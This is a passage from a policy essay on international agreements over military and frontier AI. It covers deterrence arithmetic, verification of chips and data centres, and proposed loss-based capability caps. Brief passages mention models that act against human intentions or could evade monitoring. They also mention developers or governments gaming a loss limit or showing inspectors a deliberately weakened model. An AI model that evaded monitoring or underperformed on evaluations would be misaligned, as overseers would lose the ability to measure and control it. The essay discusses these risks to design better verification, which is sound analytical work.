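The evidence on whether China's position has changed with its relative strength is mixed. China has backed some kind of treaty on autonomous weapons since 2016, even as its AI industry grew much stronger, but it has added conditions. It endorsed the first summit document on military AI in 2023 and declined to endorse those of 2024 and 2026. Its official papers on arms control have shifted too. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, the 1995 paper discussed China's own troop cuts and low military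 spending at length, whereas the 2025 paper has a chapter on leading international security governance and blames other states more directly. A country that grows stronger may talk less about its own restraint because it intends less of it, or because it has more subjects to cover than it had thirty years ago.

Yoder's work is a reason for caution even about the favourable evidence. A rising state has an incentive to cooperate while others can still punish it, whatever it plans to do later. China's cooperation today is therefore limited evidence of how it would behave if it took the lead in AI. The same doubt applies to the United States if it expects its lead to grow.

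Most of the evidence needed to judge Russia's sincerity is missing. Russia has consistently opposed new rules since 2017, but it could have done so out of self-interest or a considered belief that the danger is exaggerated. Grantland and colleagues describe software that Russia has developed during the war in Ukraine to extract coordinates from drone video and calculate artillery fire. These tools show that Russia finds AI useful in battle, which would be true whatever it thought of the risks. Russia's conduct at the November 2026 conference is better evidence, because supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions and Russia in return gave only its agreement to the final text.

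### Objections

One objection is that the tests treat a government as a single actor. The officers who wrote about catching up with America and the regulators who wrote about runaway AI are different people with different jobs, and both groups may be sincere. In *从技术变革到全球治理*, the Chinese observer Zhou Li (2026) likewise saw a deep conflict inside the US government over who controls AI. Zhou pointed out that American forces had reportedly used generative AI to select targets in Iran while the Pentagon listed Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

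This objection is right, but it is more a reason to change the question than to drop the tests. Asking which office would have to carry out a promise, and what that office wants, is usually more useful than asking whether "China" is sincere. A cyberspace regulator's fear of rogue agents makes it more believable that China would report an AI accident, but not that the Chinese air force would give up drone swarms. Yoder similarly argues that when states try to reassure others, observers often cannot tell which issue motivated a cooperative act, and so cannot tell how much to infer from it about the issues they care about. When Washington agreed to an incident channel in the middle of trade talks, it may have been worried about accidents, tariffs, or both.

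The third test is less reliable because governments know foreigners read their domestic publications. *Qiushi*'s editors could expect Western analysts to translate a warning about human extinction within days, and the analysts did. A domestic text is stronger evidence if it is dull, technical or embarrassing to its government abroad. By that standard, the articles by military engineers are more revealing than the *Qiushi* essay, although engineers who tell the army that it is dangerously behind are also making a case for funding.

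A state's refusal to accept a rule is the hardest behaviour to interpret, because the state may take the danger seriously but expect its rival to cheat. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* presents an analyst's view that the two countries refused at the 2026 summit because military AI is too secret for anyone to check compliance and each feared that the other would benefit from its restraint. The analyst adds that both governments thought the declaration too general to be worth signing. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, so many others were reluctant too.

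A refusal is almost no evidence of bad faith when honest states also have good reason to refuse. In the Bayesian example, suppose inspection would expose so many secrets that even a sincere state would accept it only 20% of the time, while the instrumental state would still accept it 10% of the time. A refusal would then lower the observer's estimate that the state is sincere from 56% to about 53%, instead of to 36% as before.

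Distrust is also a convenient excuse, since any government can claim it. One way to test the claim is to look at what the government asks for instead. A state that refuses a rule only because it fears cheating should be interested in ways to detect cheating, even if it wants narrower inspections than others propose. If it shows no such interest, fear of cheating is probably not its main reason.

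## Which agreements are possible between states with mixed motives

Rival states have often limited weapons without trusting each other. They do not have to be sincere to make an agreement, as long as each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. Agreements between the United States, China and Russia may therefore be possible even though the evidence about their motives is weak.

*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order, which it calls stability, while China and Russia want to change it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that if monitoring is good enough, each side will notice cheating at once and respond, so neither has to trust the other or care whether its rival wants to overturn the existing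 order.

History mostly supports Coe and Vaynman on this point. *The Purposes of Arms Control* finds that successful limits on arms served several purposes at once, because the parties rarely agreed on a single one. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, lasted thirty years, and its supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage.

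A narrower version of Trachtenberg's argument still holds. Rivals may want such different things that no agreement would leave both better off, and in that case monitoring can't help. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides in nuclear talks must be seriously open to a deal before anyone needs to work out how to enforce it.

### When keeping an agreement pays

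A simple condition shows when a state does better by keeping an agreement than by cheating:

p·L > g

A state expects to lose by cheating on an agreement if pL > g, where p is the chance that its rival detects the cheating, L is what the cheater loses from the rival's response, and g is what it gains by cheating. If g = 3 and L = 10, the chance of detection must exceed 30% to deter cheating. At 40% the expected loss is 4, which is more than the gain, but at 20% it is only 2, which is less.

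Sincere concern lowers g, because a government that fears a weapon gains less from having it. If concern reduces g from 3 to 1, the chance of detection only has to exceed 10%. So sincere concern and strong monitoring can each make up for a lack of the other.

Deterrence depends on the response as much as on detection. If L, the loss a violator suffers if caught, falls to 5, the chance of detection must exceed 60%, and if L falls below 3, even certain detection does not deter. L could fall that low with frontier AI if a secretly trained model gave its owner so much power that the rival could no longer respond.

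In Coe and Vaynman's own, more detailed model, cheating costs money and may fail, but if it succeeds, the rival immediately sees the new weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting of the future, that an attempt costs 1 and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon that leaves the cheater 40 better off than if it had been caught. The expected gain is 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3. If the deal is worth 10 to the cheater, the overall chance of losing it must again be at least 30% to deter cheating. The weapon's appearance accounts for 10 percentage points of this, so spies need to detect only about 22% of the failed attempts (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22 ≈ 0.3). The assumption that a finished weapon is visible fits a battleship but not software, for which spies or inspectors would have to provide the whole 30%.

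### Openness and military secrecy

States could make cheating easy to detect by letting each other's inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman argue that they rarely do because inspectors would learn too much. An inspector who checks a base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without giving its rival a military advantage, and sometimes no level of openness does both.

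"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" argues that inspections thorough enough to verify an agreement can also threaten the inspected state's security. It finds this problem in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even when it had no banned weapons to hide, because it thought the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared a stronger Germany. The most successful limits in those years covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside the other's territory.

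The same difficulty affects military AI, because inspectors who study a drone's targeting software can learn how to fool it. An agreement is easier to reach if it restricts something that outsiders can observe without opening the weapon.

### Two treaties without inspectors

Neither the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention nor the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers provides for routine inspections. Armies have largely complied with the laser protocol, but the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale.

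Few armies badly wanted blinding lasers, although some were interested. In 1995 a Chinese state company was offering a portable laser designed to injure enemy soldiers' eyes, and the American army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could have blinded people. The United States cancelled its laser that October. Armies could already stop an enemy soldier with a bullet, and the protocol left their other lasers legal, so g in the formula was small. An army that used the weapon would also have been fairly likely to be detected, because doctors would have noticed the burned retinas. The protocol is therefore good evidence that states can give up a weapon of little value, but weak evidence that they would give up one they needed.

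The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because his advisers doubted its military value. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, hiding much of it in an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. When anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

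Here both p and L were low. There were no inspectors to find the laboratories, and a government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Some Soviet scientists later said they had believed the United States was cheating too. Inspections might have reassured them and exposed their own programme.

Governments later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft inspection rules in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing commercial secrets and research on defences against disease, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

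A ban limited to weapons with all five features on China's list would resemble the laser protocol, since hardly any army would want such weapons. Limits on frontier AI would be more like the biological convention, because the forbidden work could be valuable and look like civilian research.

### Nuclear analogies and the problem of checking software

Researchers who favour AI agreements often cite nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them.

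Critics reply that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which helps to tell a power programme from a weapons programme. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace separating permitted computations from forbidden ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that trained experts can independently check physical measurements against objective standards. Methods for interpreting the inside of an AI model, however, are not yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

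How well the nuclear analogy works depends on what the agreement limits. Frontier models need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which use a lot of electricity. A state can count and locate these chips somewhat as nuclear inspectors track uranium. But an autonomous drone may need only a small, common chip, and its owner could change its software the day after inspectors approved it.

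Civilian uses also make agreement difficult. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian benefits. A country can shut a nerve gas factory without disrupting much else, but many of its hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on the same data centres that train frontier models.

### What inspectors could check now

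Most proposals for verifying limits on frontier AI start with chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes an approach in which an agreement sets a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and inspectors have to account for everything above it. The study covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether a state could cheat with ordinary consumer hardware.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspectors' visits to data centres as feasible with present technology, but notes that they take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. A stricter regime would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and constant monitoring for deception, which nobody can yet do reliably.

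Between visits, a state might rely on monitoring devices built into chips, but each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the data centre's connection to the outside world instead. This would produce raw evidence about how the chips were used, but inspectors would still need other methods to tell whether that use was allowed.

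In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are fairly hopeful. They argue that although many ideal technical solutions don't exist yet, more physical access can often replace them. They are probably right about the engineering, but the approach requires a kind of openness that governments have usually refused.

If monitoring fails to reassure a rival, a state can switch off its chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This check is convincing, but it greatly increases the cost of the agreement because the state also loses the income from running existing models. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore treats it as a last resort.

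*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, found little clarity about how to combine these methods so that each covers another's weaknesses. Research on verification can also help cheaters, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that it could be used this way.

Monitoring that is adequate when an agreement begins may become inadequate later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader that pauses its frontier AI while a follower catches up. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, but it has less to learn as the gap closes. The leader therefore stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. Meanwhile, computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier faster, and its rival has less time to respond.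 In one of Gan's examples, cooperation is possible for 18.9 months, but this figure depends on the example's assumptions and doesn't predict how long a real pause would last. The mechanism is more useful than the figure, because it suggests that negotiators should plan to strengthen monitoring or limit chip growth over time.

### Five candidate agreements

The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on the condition for keeping agreements and on what the two governments have said and done. "Need for trust" means how much each side would have to rely on the other's good faith after using the available checks.

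| Agreement | Cost to the United States | Cost to China | Ease of checking | Need for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Very low | Very low | Very hard | Low, because cheating gains little |
| Channel for AI incidents | Low | Low | Partial, since some hidden incidents come out | Moderate |
| Ban on uncontrollable or indiscriminate weapons | Low | Low | Hard before use, easier afterwards | Low if the definition is narrow |
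| Two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Hard | High |
| Limits on frontier models | High | High, but lower if a common ceiling stops the leader first | Fair for large data centres, poor for software and research | High without intrusive inspections |

An agreement to keep humans in control of launching nuclear weapons is nearly impossible to verify, because no government will show a rival its command system. It can still hold, since leaders rarely want to hand that decision to a machine. The main exception is a state that fears an enemy could kill its leaders in a first strike, which gives it some reason to automate its retaliation. The Soviet Union partly automated its response with a system called Perimeter, though by most accounts officers on duty would still have decided whether to launch.

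A government can cheat on an incident channel, such as the one Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026, by not reporting an incident. It might stay silent to avoid embarrassment or to hide a weakness in its networks. But its rival may then discover the damage and mistake an accident for an attack, and that risk gives even a hostile government a reason to use the channel. The channel would be more useful if the two governments agreed in advance that a warning was not an admission of fault.

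A ban on uncontrollable or indiscriminate weapons would cover more than China's proposal, because a weapon with either feature would be banned. Most armies would still give up little. But Russia and Ukraine both use drones that may lose their radio links to jamming. If "uncontrollable" covered any weapon that operators can't recall at every moment, the ban could prohibit drones that both countries depend on. Negotiators could instead require a weapon to stop after a set time or outside a set area, as the Pentagon's directive already does in some cases.

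States would give up more under a two-tier treaty because it would restrict weapons that their armies want. Members of the CCW have not agreed to produce one, but they still could under their mandate to work on an instrument until 2028. The rules would cover how long a weapon may search, where, and for what, and a rival can't see these settings from a satellite. Armies could keep sealed records of who or what selected each target and open them after an alleged violation. But a state at war would be reluctant to release them, and outsiders would need a way to confirm that nobody had altered them.

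### How to measure a frontier model

Limits on frontier models need a unit of measurement as well as inspectors. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as the unit. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

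Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman broadened this proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair only if companies wait until they reach a limit to decide the conditions for raising it, rather than fixing them beforehand.

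Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to relying on loss. They concern the two main stages of training. Loss measures the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, but not the second, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and developers reward good results.

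凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also warned that developers could change their training in ways that made the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside. A limit on the first stage would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. He wanted companies to track a finished model's abilities too, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

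The first objection does not make a cap on loss useless. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, at a given perplexity, the ability scores of open-weight models rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading private models behaved the same way, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially if a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into other methods.

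In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports using perplexity as one measure among several. He notes that scores also depend on the test text and how the model divides text into pieces, so two companies' figures may not be comparable. He also quotes an employee of METR, an independent evaluator, who thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, because developers keep getting more out of the same chips. Any agreement that only counts chips therefore has a serious weakness.

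The dispute matters even more for an agreement between states. Two companies that both want a limit can correct a bad measure together, but a government that wants to cheat could show inspectors a deliberately weakened model. To prevent that, inspectors would need access to the government's best model and proof that no better one existed. Kaplan's additional measures would make the limit harder to evade but would also require more openness.

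Each company could lose from the limit the other prefers, so their arguments may be self-interested. But both have also acted. OpenAI published its figures, which gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, Landymore reports, mainly to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Neither step binds a government, and American companies that slowed down alone would give Chinese developers time to catch up.

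### Agreements without the great powers

If the great powers refuse, other states can still make rules among themselves. Campaigners for a treaty outside the CCW point to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2024 the United States supplied such mines to Ukraine, which is a member. Finland and Lithuania later decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. The war in Ukraine had raised the value of having the forbidden weapon, which is g in the formula.

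A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stop its members from buying them or exporting parts for them, and would give campaigners a standard for judging countries that don't join. Its rules could be stricter than those Russia and the United States would accept in Geneva. But it would do little to restrain those two directly, and a country that expected to fight one of them might not join.

Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 on frontier AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists six governments and ten companies. The declaration was open to further signatures, which may explain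 some of the difference. Neither list includes the United States or China.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, so the declaration covers some leading American developers even though their government did not sign. No Chinese developer is on either list. The developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training, and to disclose known risks. The signatories also want common methods for testing models and agreed to publish non-sensitive results.

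The declaration's weaker passages concern checking. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to decide when that is. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents, but agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for this would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration sets no penalty for breaking a promise, which supports that criticism. Published test results could still make a broken promise easier to detect, and a customer or regulator could then respond.

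At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said the UN's scientific panel on AI and its dialogue on AI governance could help.

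One year is very little time for a binding global agreement, and the United States has rejected global governance of AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that the industry is also divided, with executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX urging a slowdown while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. Common tests and a shared format for reporting incidents are more realistic within the year, because smaller states could start using them without American or Chinese consent. Adding independent inspectors to the framework could raise the chance of detecting a violation, but governments would still have to penalize the violator. The United States and China have the most to withhold, including chips and access to the best models.
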